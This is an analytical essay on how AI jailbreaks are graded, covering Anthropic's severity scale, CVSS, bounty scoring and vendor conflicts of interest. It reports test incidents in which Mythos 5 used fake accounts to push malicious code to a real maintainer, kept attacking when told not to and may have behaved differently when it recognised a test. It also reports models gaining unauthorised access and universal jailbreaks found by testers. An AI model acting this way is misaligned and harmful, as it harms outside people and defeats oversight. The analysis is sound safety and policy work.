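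Anthropic trained a new classifier to get the model back into use. It blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Resilient Cyber says CAISI also verified the 99 per cent figure, but Anthropic claimed only that CAISI agreed about the safeguards' overall strength. If Anthropic's account is right, the Commerce Department's own specialists thought well of the original safeguards, which the department had treated as a security risk.

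### Why GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead

GPT-5.6 Sol had worse reported jailbreaks, and the government let OpenAI release it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before launch, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks to find vulnerabilities and develop exploits. The jailbroken model appeared to keep its full ability on public tests of offensive hacking.

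The institute's testers had help that a real attacker would lack. They could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, see the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and watch how the classifiers labelled each attempt. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks the testers reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

OpenAI's automated search found another jailbreak. On CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks, the model solved 83.6 per cent without a jailbreak and 83.0 per cent with this one when OpenAI turned the blocking off, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's capability. With the safeguards on, the attack at first succeeded on 10 per cent of tasks, then on none after OpenAI strengthened them. This is good evidence that OpenAI fixed this attack, but the institute expects more jailbreaks, which is a reason not to assume the safeguards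 will stop others.

*Policy Pulse* cites Fortune's comparison of the two cases and calls the institute's finding arguably worse than Amazon's, because the jailbreaks were universal and enabled exploit development as well as bug-finding. Several differences between the cases might still explain why the government acted against only one model.

Timing is the simplest explanation. OpenAI could work on the institute's findings while few people had access to Sol, whereas the government learned of Amazon's findings after Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public. But timing would justify a short suspension better than one that lasted over two weeks, and OpenAI released Sol even though the institute expected more jailbreaks.

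The models also differed in what a jailbreak might expose. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and Fable 5 has the same abilities behind its safeguards. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi judged Sol a substantial improvement on GPT-5.5 but still short of Mythos, and OpenAI found that Sol could not carry out a complete attack on a hardened target by itself. A government worried about the worst jailbreak someone might find next could therefore reasonably be stricter with Fable. It could also worry more about Amazon's simple technique than about jailbreaks that required specialists with privileged access.

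Nobody outside the government knows whether the officials who cleared Sol had seen the institute's results or compared the two models, or whether Jassy's contact with the White House made a difference. *Policy Pulse* points out that the executive branch decided both cases at its own discretion, without a statute or a public comment period. OpenAI accepted the limited preview as a short-term step but did not want it to "become the long-term default".

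An executive order of 2 June gave several agencies until 1 August to devise a test for which models are capable enough in cybersecurity to qualify for closer government engagement. The test is classified and measures a model's capabilities, so it would not provide a public way to grade jailbreaks.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic outlined its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale on 30 June, in the post that announced Fable 5's return, and published a fuller draft a few days later. It is working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and graders score each one on four axes.

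| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences (4 points, the maximum) |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability (0 points) | It works across many offensive tasks |
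| Ease of weaponisation | The effort and skill needed to turn a known technique into a working attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential (0 points) | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be (full marks) |

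A technique that testers can find with standard effort falls between the extremes of discoverability, according to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026).

Capability gain depends on whether a jailbreak's output helps people who already know how to attack computers, while ease of weaponisation depends on how skilled the attacker must be at prompting language models. A jailbreak that only an expert prompter can use may still produce an attack that no human expert could have written. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because the attacker must still supply the expertise to find one working exploit among twenty broken ones.

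Graders add the four scores and convert the total into a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. In Mitchell's examples, a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, and a harmless demonstration of SQL injection copied from common tutorials is CJS-0.

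Adding scores makes sense if each point multiplies the risk by roughly the same amount. If one point on any axis triples the risk, two points raise it ninefold, so adding points has the same effect as multiplying risks. But a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new should multiply the risk by zero, and adding points cannot do that. Anthropic handles this case with a separate rule that stops the scoring when capability gain is zero and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad or easy to use it is.

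Graders may raise the calculated level if the sum seems to understate the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include that nobody can fix the jailbreak soon, that it becomes worse when combined with other known jailbreaks, and that a single output is dangerous enough to require a response by itself.

The floor limits a vendor's discretion less than it seems to. A vendor that wants a lower level cannot change the total directly, but it can give a lower score on one of the axes, and scoring the axes involves most of the judgement.

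The sum can also produce odd rankings. Suppose every axis ran from 0 to 4. A prompt that offers very little help but works on everything, is easy to use and is already public would score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. A universal jailbreak that gives expert-level help, takes a little skill to use and is still secret would score 4 + 4 + 3 + 0 = 11. Most security teams would probably worry more about the second. The scale allows a level to be raised in such cases, but the vendor decides whether to do so.

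The levels are meant to guide the response. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one already causing devastating harm to a power grid, Anthropic promises to start putting preliminary defences in place as soon as it confirms the severity. The draft sets no deadline for fixing jailbreaks at other levels, so someone who reports a CJS-2 jailbreak cannot tell from the grade when to expect a fix.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

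Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging component. The flaw, which became public in December 2021, let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model at that time and getting it to find the flaw, when no other tool or model could.

The capability gain would have been high. Breadth would be zero if the jailbreak found only this one flaw, and discoverability would be zero if the finder told only the vendor. On the invented 0-to-4 scoring, a 4 for capability gain and a 3 for ease would give a total of 7 out of 16. Graders could then raise the level, because Anthropic mentions a new, hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely deployed software as a reason to do so.

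Every vulnerability scanner now detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that gets a current model to find it provides no capability gain, and the scoring stops at CJS-0. The model's behaviour is the same in both years, and only the other available tools have changed.

A grade of zero is sensible if the jailbreak can do nothing except find Log4Shell. But a finder may demonstrate a technique on an old flaw because doing so is harmless, and the same technique might also make the model find unknown flaws. In that case, a vendor that grades only the demonstration will give a dangerous jailbreak a zero, and finders will learn that they must produce something dangerous to receive a serious grade.

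The Amazon report raises the same problem. Anthropic first said that the demonstration it had seen identified a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. It later said that the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, but did not describe any attempt to use the technique on harder targets. Results from such a test would make its conclusion stronger.

### Choosing the baseline

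Capability gain depends on which tools the grader counts as already available. Anthropic mentions scanners, public attack frameworks and fuzzers (programs that feed software malformed input until it breaks), along with "comparable publicly deployed resources". The draft does not specify who decides which resources belong on the list.

In the Fable case, the grade could depend on this choice of baseline. If the baseline includes other language models, Anthropic's tests imply little or no capability gain, and Amazon's jailbreak is probably CJS-0. If it includes only conventional tools, a model that finds flaws and writes exploit code on request may offer some gain. Officials who thought Fable 5 had given attackers something valuable and Anthropic staff who disagreed could both have been right if they used different baselines.

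Counting other companies' models also creates a collective problem. Suppose five vendors' models can all write the same exploit once jailbroken. Each vendor can truthfully grade its own jailbreak at zero, because attackers could use the other four models instead. All five jailbreaks then score zero, even though attackers have five sources for the exploit.

This worry is realistic because safeguards differ widely between vendors. In July 2026 Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 were not broken, but those of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 were broken for less than $300 each. If anyone can jailbreak Grok for less than $300, its abilities are arguably available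 to attackers. A jailbreak of Fable that unlocked only those abilities would then score zero because another company's safeguards were weak.

But ignoring the baseline would be worse. A vendor would have to treat ordinary bug-finding as an emergency because attackers can use it too, and would probably respond by blocking defenders who do the same work every day. Comparison with other models is the right test for deciding whether to withdraw one product, since withdrawing it achieves little if attackers can switch to another, but not for judging the total danger from all models. Graders could report two scores for capability gain, one against conventional tools and one against other models. A jailbreak that scored high on the first and zero on the second would indicate an industry-wide problem.

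The date of the comparison also matters. If a vendor receives a report in June and grades it in August, a rival may have released an equally capable model in between. Graders should therefore set the baseline as of the day the report arrives and record any later fall in severity separately.

### How secrecy lowers the grade

A jailbreak scores zero on discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, but gets full marks once it is public. In the example above, the finder could raise the secret universal jailbreak's grade from 11 points to 15, above the weak public prompt's, just by publishing it.

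Scoring a published method higher is correct as a measure of present danger, because more people can use it. But the grade also decides how quickly the vendor acts, so the rule rewards the wrong conduct. A finder who reports privately gets a lower score, and perhaps a slower response, than one who posts the method on X. The scoring thus includes the pressure on vendors that Schneier attributed to full disclosure.

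Anthropic's wording also leaves it unclear how to score a technique that is both confidential and easy to find, as Amazon's apparently was. A technique "so easy to find that it might as well be public" gets full marks, but one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. Zero would be a mistake here, because others could find the same technique even if one finder keeps it confidential. It would be safer to score how much work an independent attacker would need, and to record separately whether the method has leaked. The grade would then stay the same whether or not the finder publishes, and a leak could shorten the vendor's deadline.

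The AI Security Institute's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol show how much a rating depends on discoverability. They would probably score high on capability gain and breadth, and also on ease, since the model could carry out long tasks. They would score zero on discoverability because the institute reported them in confidence, although its testers often needed only hours. Amazon's jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 if the graders accepted Anthropic's tests. By Anthropic's scale, then, the government acted against the less serious case. But Anthropic drafted the scale after the dispute had begun, and had an interest in its own case being rated as minor.

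### CVSS and its record

The obvious model for such a scale is CVSS, the scoring system for software flaws, which runs from 0 to 10. Its base score combines how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw with how much damage results. In version 3.1, the damage part starts from

impact = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A),

where C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for no loss, 0.22 for a low loss and 0.56 for a high one. A flaw that causes a high loss of all three has an impact of about 0.91. If all three are 0, the impact is 0 and so is the whole score, however easy the attack.

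Barton-Cooper's jailbreak caused none of these losses, so CVSS would give it 0 out of 10. CVSS measures harm to the system that contains the flaw, but the harm from a jailbreak usually falls on someone else. The two systems also treat time differently. Log4Shell received a 10 in 2021, and its base score is still 10 because that score does not depend on what other tools can find.

CVSS has been used for nearly two decades but has a poor record as a guide to which flaws to fix first. Resilient Cyber cites research showing that choosing flaws by CVSS severity alone works about as well as choosing them at random. The score does not reflect whether attackers are using a flaw or whether they can reach the affected machine. The US cybersecurity agency CISA no longer bases federal repair deadlines on CVSS and now uses a decision procedure called SSVC.

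Another system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, organisations that use it can cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work. An equivalent for jailbreaks would be valuable but harder to build. EPSS uses attack data from several security companies, whereas attempts to jailbreak a hosted model are recorded mainly in the vendor's own logs. Outsiders could not produce the estimate unless vendors shared that data.

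Resilient Cyber also objects that a jailbreak's danger depends on where the model runs. A technique that is a nuisance in a customer service chatbot is an emergency in an agent that can change a company's live systems. Anthropic's four axes leave this out, so each business that uses the model would have to adjust the grade itself, which most businesses never did with CVSS scores.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, is developing a broader scale, AIVSS, that also covers poisoned training data and misbehaving agents. The project's founding members include people from government agencies, universities, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. Resilient Cyber's author, who is one of them, thinks OWASP is the most natural choice to own a jailbreak scale, because vendors would lack credibility if they owned the scale used to grade their own products.

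So far this work has stayed within the industry. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported on 10 November that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style rating based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. According to the Forum's own record, the executive director of the industry-supported body told a subcommittee that its six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A shared scale would let people compare grades between these companies, but xAI was not among them, and all six members have jailbreaks of their own models to grade.

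### Grading biological jailbreaks

Anthropic's scale does not cover biology, where grading is harder. An expert can run exploit code on an isolated computer to see whether it works. But nobody can safely make a pathogen to check a chatbot's instructions, so graders have to judge the text.

0DIN, which pays bounties for AI flaws, describes its scoring method in *Jailbreak Evaluation*. The anthrax test looks for signs that an answer covers particular stages of production, gives each a weight and checks for numerical details. A jailbreak needs 70 per cent to qualify for a bounty. Grading this way is quick and repeatable, but an answer can contain the expected kinds of detail and still be wrong, so one with invented numbers might score as well as one with working instructions.

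0DIN also gives each jailbreak technique an overall score from 0 to 10:

score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors affected + 0.15 × models affected + 0.3 × flexibility across subjects + 0.3 × danger of the output).

Here breadth includes the number of vendors affected, which is not covered by Anthropic's four axes. That suits a transferable jailbreak, since several companies need to fix it. But a jailbreak with full marks for flexibility and danger, and almost none for the number of products affected, scores only about 6 out of 10. That seems far too low for a jailbreak that yields instructions for a mass-casualty weapon, since an attacker needs only one model. The formula also has no term for what an attacker could learn elsewhere, which avoids the dispute over baselines but gives textbook knowledge and new help the same marks.

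### Checking a vendor's grades

A finder who disagrees with a grade usually has to argue with the company that gave it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that AI companies contest the severity even of findings from FAR.AI. The proposed remedies are a public rubric, appeals heard by outsiders and published figures on how often appeals succeed.

A public rubric lets finders predict a grade and identify which part of the grade they dispute. Anthropic's draft already does much of this for cyber jailbreaks. Its largest gap is the baseline, which Anthropic could define with a dated list of the tools and models that graders compare against, preferably chosen by someone other than a vendor.

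A biological rubric needs more care because a complete marking guide would describe what a correct weapon recipe contains. The vendor could publish the criteria, weights and pass mark, and leave the answer key with a government institute. Entrants in the OpenAI and Anthropic bounties would still learn much more than they do now.

An outside appeal would help when both sides accept the rubric but score the same evidence differently. Anthropic arranged something close to one when it showed Amazon's report to Moussouris, but it picked the reviewer itself, and the government did not have to listen. A proper appeal needs a reviewer whom neither party chose, with access to the prompts, the outputs and the model as it was on the day of the report. Software offers a partial precedent, since finders can take some disputes over CVE numbers to MITRE. A government institute or the clearinghouse that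 some reformers propose could hear appeals about jailbreaks.

People may use a universal jailbreak while an appeal is pending, so the vendor should act on the higher of the two disputed grades until the reviewer decides. This could create some unnecessary work and block some harmless requests, as Anthropic's new classifier did. Reviewers could discourage frivolous appeals by requiring finders to name the axis they dispute and give evidence for a different score.

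Statistics on overturned grades would show whether a vendor's errors form a pattern, but they are easy to misread. Suppose a vendor grades 200 jailbreaks, finders appeal 20 of the grades and the reviewer overturns 10. That is half of the appeals but only 5 per cent of all grades, so the vendor should publish both figures. Nearly all the overturned grades will also have been too low, because finders rarely appeal a grade for being too high, so appeals alone cannot show that a vendor leans towards low grades.

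Regrading a random sample of reports can show whether a vendor tends to grade jailbreaks too low. Suppose the reviewer regrades 100 randomly chosen reports and disagrees with the vendor on ten, nine of which the vendor graded too low. If the vendor were equally likely to err in either direction, nine or more of the ten would be too low only about one time in a hundred. The vendor could publish these counts without revealing any prompts, even for biological jailbreaks still under a non-disclosure agreement.

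## The conflict of interest when the vendor reviews its own flaws

Regrading a random sample can show whether a vendor grades jailbreaks of its own models too leniently. But it covers only the flaws that someone looked for and reported, and it doesn't affect whether the public hears about them. Handling a flaw involves three roles. A finder looks for it, a reviewer judges whether it counts and how serious it is, and a publisher decides what to say and when. When an outsider reports a flaw, the vendor usually reviews it and shares the role of publisher. When the vendor's own staff find the flaw, the vendor fills all three roles.

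| Role | What the role controls | How self-interest could distort it | An example of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finder | Which models, subjects and attacks to test, and for how long | Testing where the product is strong, or stopping early | A bounty that asks only about biology cannot turn up help with cyberattacks |
| Reviewer | Whether a result is a flaw, and how severe | Reading unclear cases leniently, or choosing a favourable baseline | Anthropic ruled within a day that a report on Claude Code fell outside its threat model |
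| Publisher | What to announce, in how much detail, and when | Leaving out or delaying bad news | OpenAI renewed its biology bounty without announcing whether anyone had won |

Omissions in the three roles compound. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has 100 serious flaws. The testers find 60 of them in the places they look, the reviewer grades 42 of those as serious, and the publisher announces half of the 42, so the public hears of 21. Even if the publisher announced all 42, the public would still not hear of the other 58, which the testers missed or the reviewer dismissed.

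### Conflict of interest and misconduct

A conflict of interest exists when someone with a duty to judge a question has something to gain from one of the answers. A person in that position may still judge fairly. A judge who owns shares in a company steps aside from its lawsuit before anyone knows how the judge would have ruled. Misconduct is an act, such as hiding a report or falsifying a result, and accusing someone of it requires evidence that they did it. Anthropic had a conflict of interest when it rejected Wiz's report on Claude Code, as any vendor would have had, but that is not evidence that its staff gave a dishonest opinion.

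A vendor's review can be biased even when its staff are honest. Suppose a vendor receives 60 unclear reports in a year. A neutral reviewer would grade 30 of them as serious, but the vendor's staff grade only 20 that way. The vendor then counts ten fewer serious flaws, though its staff could defend each decision. The lack of proven misconduct at AI vendors is therefore weak evidence that their reviews are unbiased, and a lenient overall record would not prove bad faith.

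### The argument against vendor-run review

The case against leaving review to vendors has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A vendor loses reputation, sales or legal protection when people learn of a serious flaw in its product.
2. The vendor has discretion over the finding, since it decides what counts, how severe it is and what to publish.
3. Outsiders cannot check how the vendor used that discretion.
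4. The vendor's reports will therefore tend to understate its flaws.

The Fable 5 dispute supports the premise about losses, because a single finding that reached the US government led to a new Anthropic model being taken off the market for more than two weeks. The best objection is that vendors suffer from misuse too. If a chatbot helped someone carry out a deadly attack, its maker could face lawsuits, new regulation and a collapse in sales. That gives vendors a strong reason to find and fix serious flaws, but a much weaker reason to publish them, since publicity after a fix hurts the vendor and brings it little benefit. Most of the harm from misuse also falls on strangers, and investigators may never trace an attack to a particular model.

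As for discretion, a vendor knows its system better than anybody else, so its judgement may be the best available. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence for this. The researchers studied why an Anthropic model had attacked real people during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where they work. They could offer only indirect evidence about the causes because they lacked information on how Anthropic had trained the model. However, Anthropic gave them the model's full written reasoning, and they ran the model without its usual filters, which was enough to measure how often the behaviour occurred. A vendor's knowledge is a reason to involve it in every investigation, but it can share that knowledge without being the sole judge.

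The premise about checking leaves out the vendor's need for researchers' goodwill, which restrains the vendor even when nobody can inspect its files. A company that buries good reports will soon stop receiving them, and the finders may post their next jailbreaks on X instead. This restraint depends on finders being free to tell one another how the vendor treated them, as Wiz did and as participants in the biology bounties may not. It also doesn't protect the public when a vendor stays silent about flaws its own employees discover, because no outside finder knows about them.

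A vendor can also gain by making its model sound dangerous. A warning that a model can break into well-defended networks also advertises it to companies that want to test their own networks. Alarm may encourage rules that only large vendors can afford to follow, and it can justify limiting sales of a model to chosen partners.

This opposite bias does not cancel the first, because the two affect different claims. A vendor benefits most if the public believes that its model is extremely capable and that its safeguards hold, so it has reason to exaggerate the model's abilities and play down flaws in the safeguards. The incentive to exaggerate can reverse if the vendor has promised stricter precautions above a certain level of capability, because it then has a reason to rate its model just below that level. This supports a narrower conclusion than critics sometimes draw: vendors will lean towards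 the answer that harms them least, which for flaws in safeguards usually means understatement.

### Evidence from auditors and drug trials

Nobody has measured this bias in AI with a controlled experiment, but economists have done so for pollution audits. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions, and each factory chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on 473 plants, run with the state's regulator. The researchers chose 233 plants at random for a new system, in which a lottery assigned the auditors and a central fund paid them a fixed fee. Other engineers repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year accurate auditors earned more. The remaining plants kept the old system.

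Auditors under the old system reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine soot and dust), but repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average.

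Random selection makes this strong evidence that the auditors' dependence on their clients distorted the reports. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show that payment alone was to blame. It also studied hired auditors, whereas a vendor that reviews its own product has no outside auditor at all. The comparison fits best where a vendor picks its outside reviewer, as Anthropic did when it showed Amazon's report on Fable 5 to Katie Moussouris, although she was not paid. The largest difference is that an engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again and compare the reading with a legal limit, while reviewers of jailbreaks often disagree about what to measure. A bias of the same size would therefore be much harder to detect in a jailbreak review.

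Medicine provides a broader but less rigorous comparison. Cochrane, a network that pools medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), which combined 75 papers comparing manufacturer-funded drug and device studies with studies funded by others. The manufacturers' studies were 27 per cent more likely to find that the product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 19 to 37) and 34 per cent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (19 to 51). If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 industry studies would.

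The usual signs of poor research did not explain the gap. Industry studies were about as good as the others at randomising patients and following them up, and better at concealing who had received which treatment, but their conclusions matched their own results less often. The bias may have come from decisions that the standard checks miss, such as comparing a new drug with a weak competitor or leaving disappointing studies unpublished. The study's funder and publisher make these decisions. An AI vendor's tests could be just as careful and still give too reassuring a picture, because the vendor chose what to test, who would attack it and which results to announce.

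The 27 per cent figure does not apply to AI. Lundh and colleagues compared existing studies, so some of the difference may arise because manufacturers pay for trials of drugs that are likely to work. Their data on harms, the closest equivalent to a safety flaw, were too sparse to show a difference. Medicine also has public trial registers, which help outsiders notice when results never appear, whereas AI vendors have no such register for safety tests.

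### Two accounts of the same test

The closest thing to a repeat measurement for AI is a pair of reports on a July 2026 test. AISI instructed seven models to retrieve protected data from simulated networks. It deliberately gave them internet access and turned off the vendors' filters against cyberattacks. In the worst run, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, says the institute found no resulting real-world harm.

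AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of the model's behaviour on 23 October. The table includes AISI's count from August.

| | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Stake in the outcome | Designed the test and opened the internet connection | Made the model |
| Extent of the problem | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 | Unsanctioned actions in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 |
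| View of Mythos 5 | The worst of eight models in a later comparison | "A severe form of dishonesty" |
| Why newer Anthropic models did better | Better training or awareness of being tested, with no way to tell which | Better training may have contributed |

Anthropic was as harsh as the outsider on the facts and their seriousness. The two counts agree, since the tenth run involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the figure less flattering to the company, 9 of 43 runs (21 per cent) rather than 10 of 122 (8 per cent). The phrase about dishonesty is also Anthropic's, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026).

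Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI then tested how firmly the behaviour was fixed by replaying the run in simulation and giving the model more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Even after 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, although when asked separately it usually said that an attack would harm a real person. When the researchers also told it explicitly not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. In a wider set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60 per cent of runs, compared with 32 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 8 per cent or less for the other six models.

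Anthropic and AISI disagree about why the newer Anthropic models hardly ever did this. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI could not rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised a test. AISI has some evidence for its doubt, since the possibility of an alignment test came up in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2 per cent of samples but far more often in its successors' reasoning.

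Customers will care most about this question because they need to know whether the flaw is still there. Anthropic's answer is more convenient for the company than AISI's, but it may also be better informed, because Anthropic knows how it trained the newer models and AISI does not. A reader with only the two reports cannot tell whether self-interest or better information explains Anthropic's answer.

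The two reports show that a vendor can judge its own model harshly. They are much weaker evidence of what vendors do when outsiders cannot check. AISI had already made the attack public and held the transcripts, so Anthropic could not have played it down without risking contradiction. The two teams also shared and discussed their findings as they worked, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be. The conflict-of-interest argument assumes that outsiders cannot check the vendor's review. Here they could, so the argument does not predict much understatement in this case.

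Anthropic's first public comment had been milder. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the company said in August that the incident "underscores the need for a broader conversation" about how to evaluate AI agents safely. That statement emphasized the test rather than the model. Anthropic had not finished its investigation by then, so caution explains the statement just as well as self-interest does.

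AISI had a conflict of interest too, because blaming the model would shift blame away from the people who connected it to the internet. AISI acknowledged that its design choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour, and that it had misconfigured some tasks so that the permitted route appeared closed. It dealt with the conflict by publishing its own mistakes and sharing the transcripts with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for independent review.

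### A search that missed an incident

Another set of incidents shows how an honest finder can understate a problem. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other people's systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them through an automated search of about 141,000 transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts, which the company noticed in August while assembling material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January.

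Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else of similar severity. It disclosed the incident and acknowledged that its first search had missed it, which is hard to reconcile with an attempt to conceal. Still, the public count would probably have stayed at three for longer if Anthropic had not been preparing files for an outsider. Requiring a vendor to hand over its records can therefore improve the vendor's own search before the outsider reads them.

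Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate the four incidents. METR has eight weeks, which the two sides can extend. It has access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with its investigators. METR can therefore act as a finder and look for cases that Anthropic did not select.

### Access for outside testers

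Outside finders can test an unreleased model only if the vendor gives them access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes an in-depth analysis of the AISI incident and the company's own. Anthropic attributed the events to failures in both security controls and model behaviour, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The company paused some external cybersecurity evaluations and tightened containment and monitoring.

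The next day Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that AISI had not tested the model before release, the first time Anthropic had left AISI out. The article cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to submit the model to AISI but gave access to similar American organisations.

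An AISI test had just sent malicious code to a stranger, which is a good reason for a pause, since any careful vendor would want to know that the next test could not do the same. It is a less clear reason to pause one institute while others kept their access, although the others may have had better containment. Whatever the motive, AISI published an embarrassing report on 4 August and missed Anthropic's next major pre-release test four weeks later. Other evaluators could conclude that candour puts their access at risk, even if Anthropic never intended to send that message.

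A vendor's conflict of interest does not always lead it to publish the more reassuring figure. By October AISI was able to include Mythos 5.1 in its comparison of eight models, and found that the model attempted to deliver malicious code in just 0.3 per cent of runs. Anthropic's own assessment, eWeek reported, found severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80 per cent with Mythos 5. The tests used different scenarios and definitions, so the figures are not directly comparable. Even so, a reader who relied on Anthropic's figure would have been more worried than one who relied on the government's.

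OpenAI's dealings with AISI are also somewhat reassuring. The institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) then reported that the model carried out such attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models. An outsider can therefore sometimes find, review and publish an unreleased model's flaws, provided the vendor grants it access.

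### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic also publishes reports on the wider risks of its models and invites METR to review parts of them. These reports cover more than single flaws, but the conflict of interest is the same because Anthropic writes the assessment and controls most of the evidence. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic showed METR both the full and redacted drafts of a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public.

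In a later review, METR (2026) examined the section of Anthropic's February report on AI taking over AI research and decided that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Some of the evidence came from a survey of how staff used the models. METR thought the survey revealed little about the overall risk because of its small sample and the coarseness and framing of its questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also says that Anthropic relied substantially on unpublished evidence, and that the reviewers did not assess whether it was right to leave this evidence out.

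The clearest example of understatement is in the August report, where Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less confident. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate slightly under two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

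The public statement was literally consistent with the indicator, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it left out the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. With a range that wide, it hardly matters whether the central figure is slightly above or below two, and readers needed to know that Anthropic itself thought both were possible. The auditors in Gujarat also favoured numbers just under a limit, although unlike Anthropic's, theirs were false.

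METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The dispute is about emphasis, not invented data. It also counts against the idea that vendors always exaggerate what their models can do, because Anthropic publicly played down the more impressive claim.

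METR had unusually good access. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data. They took no payment, although Anthropic gave them free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. But Anthropic could redact anything in METR's publications that was not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

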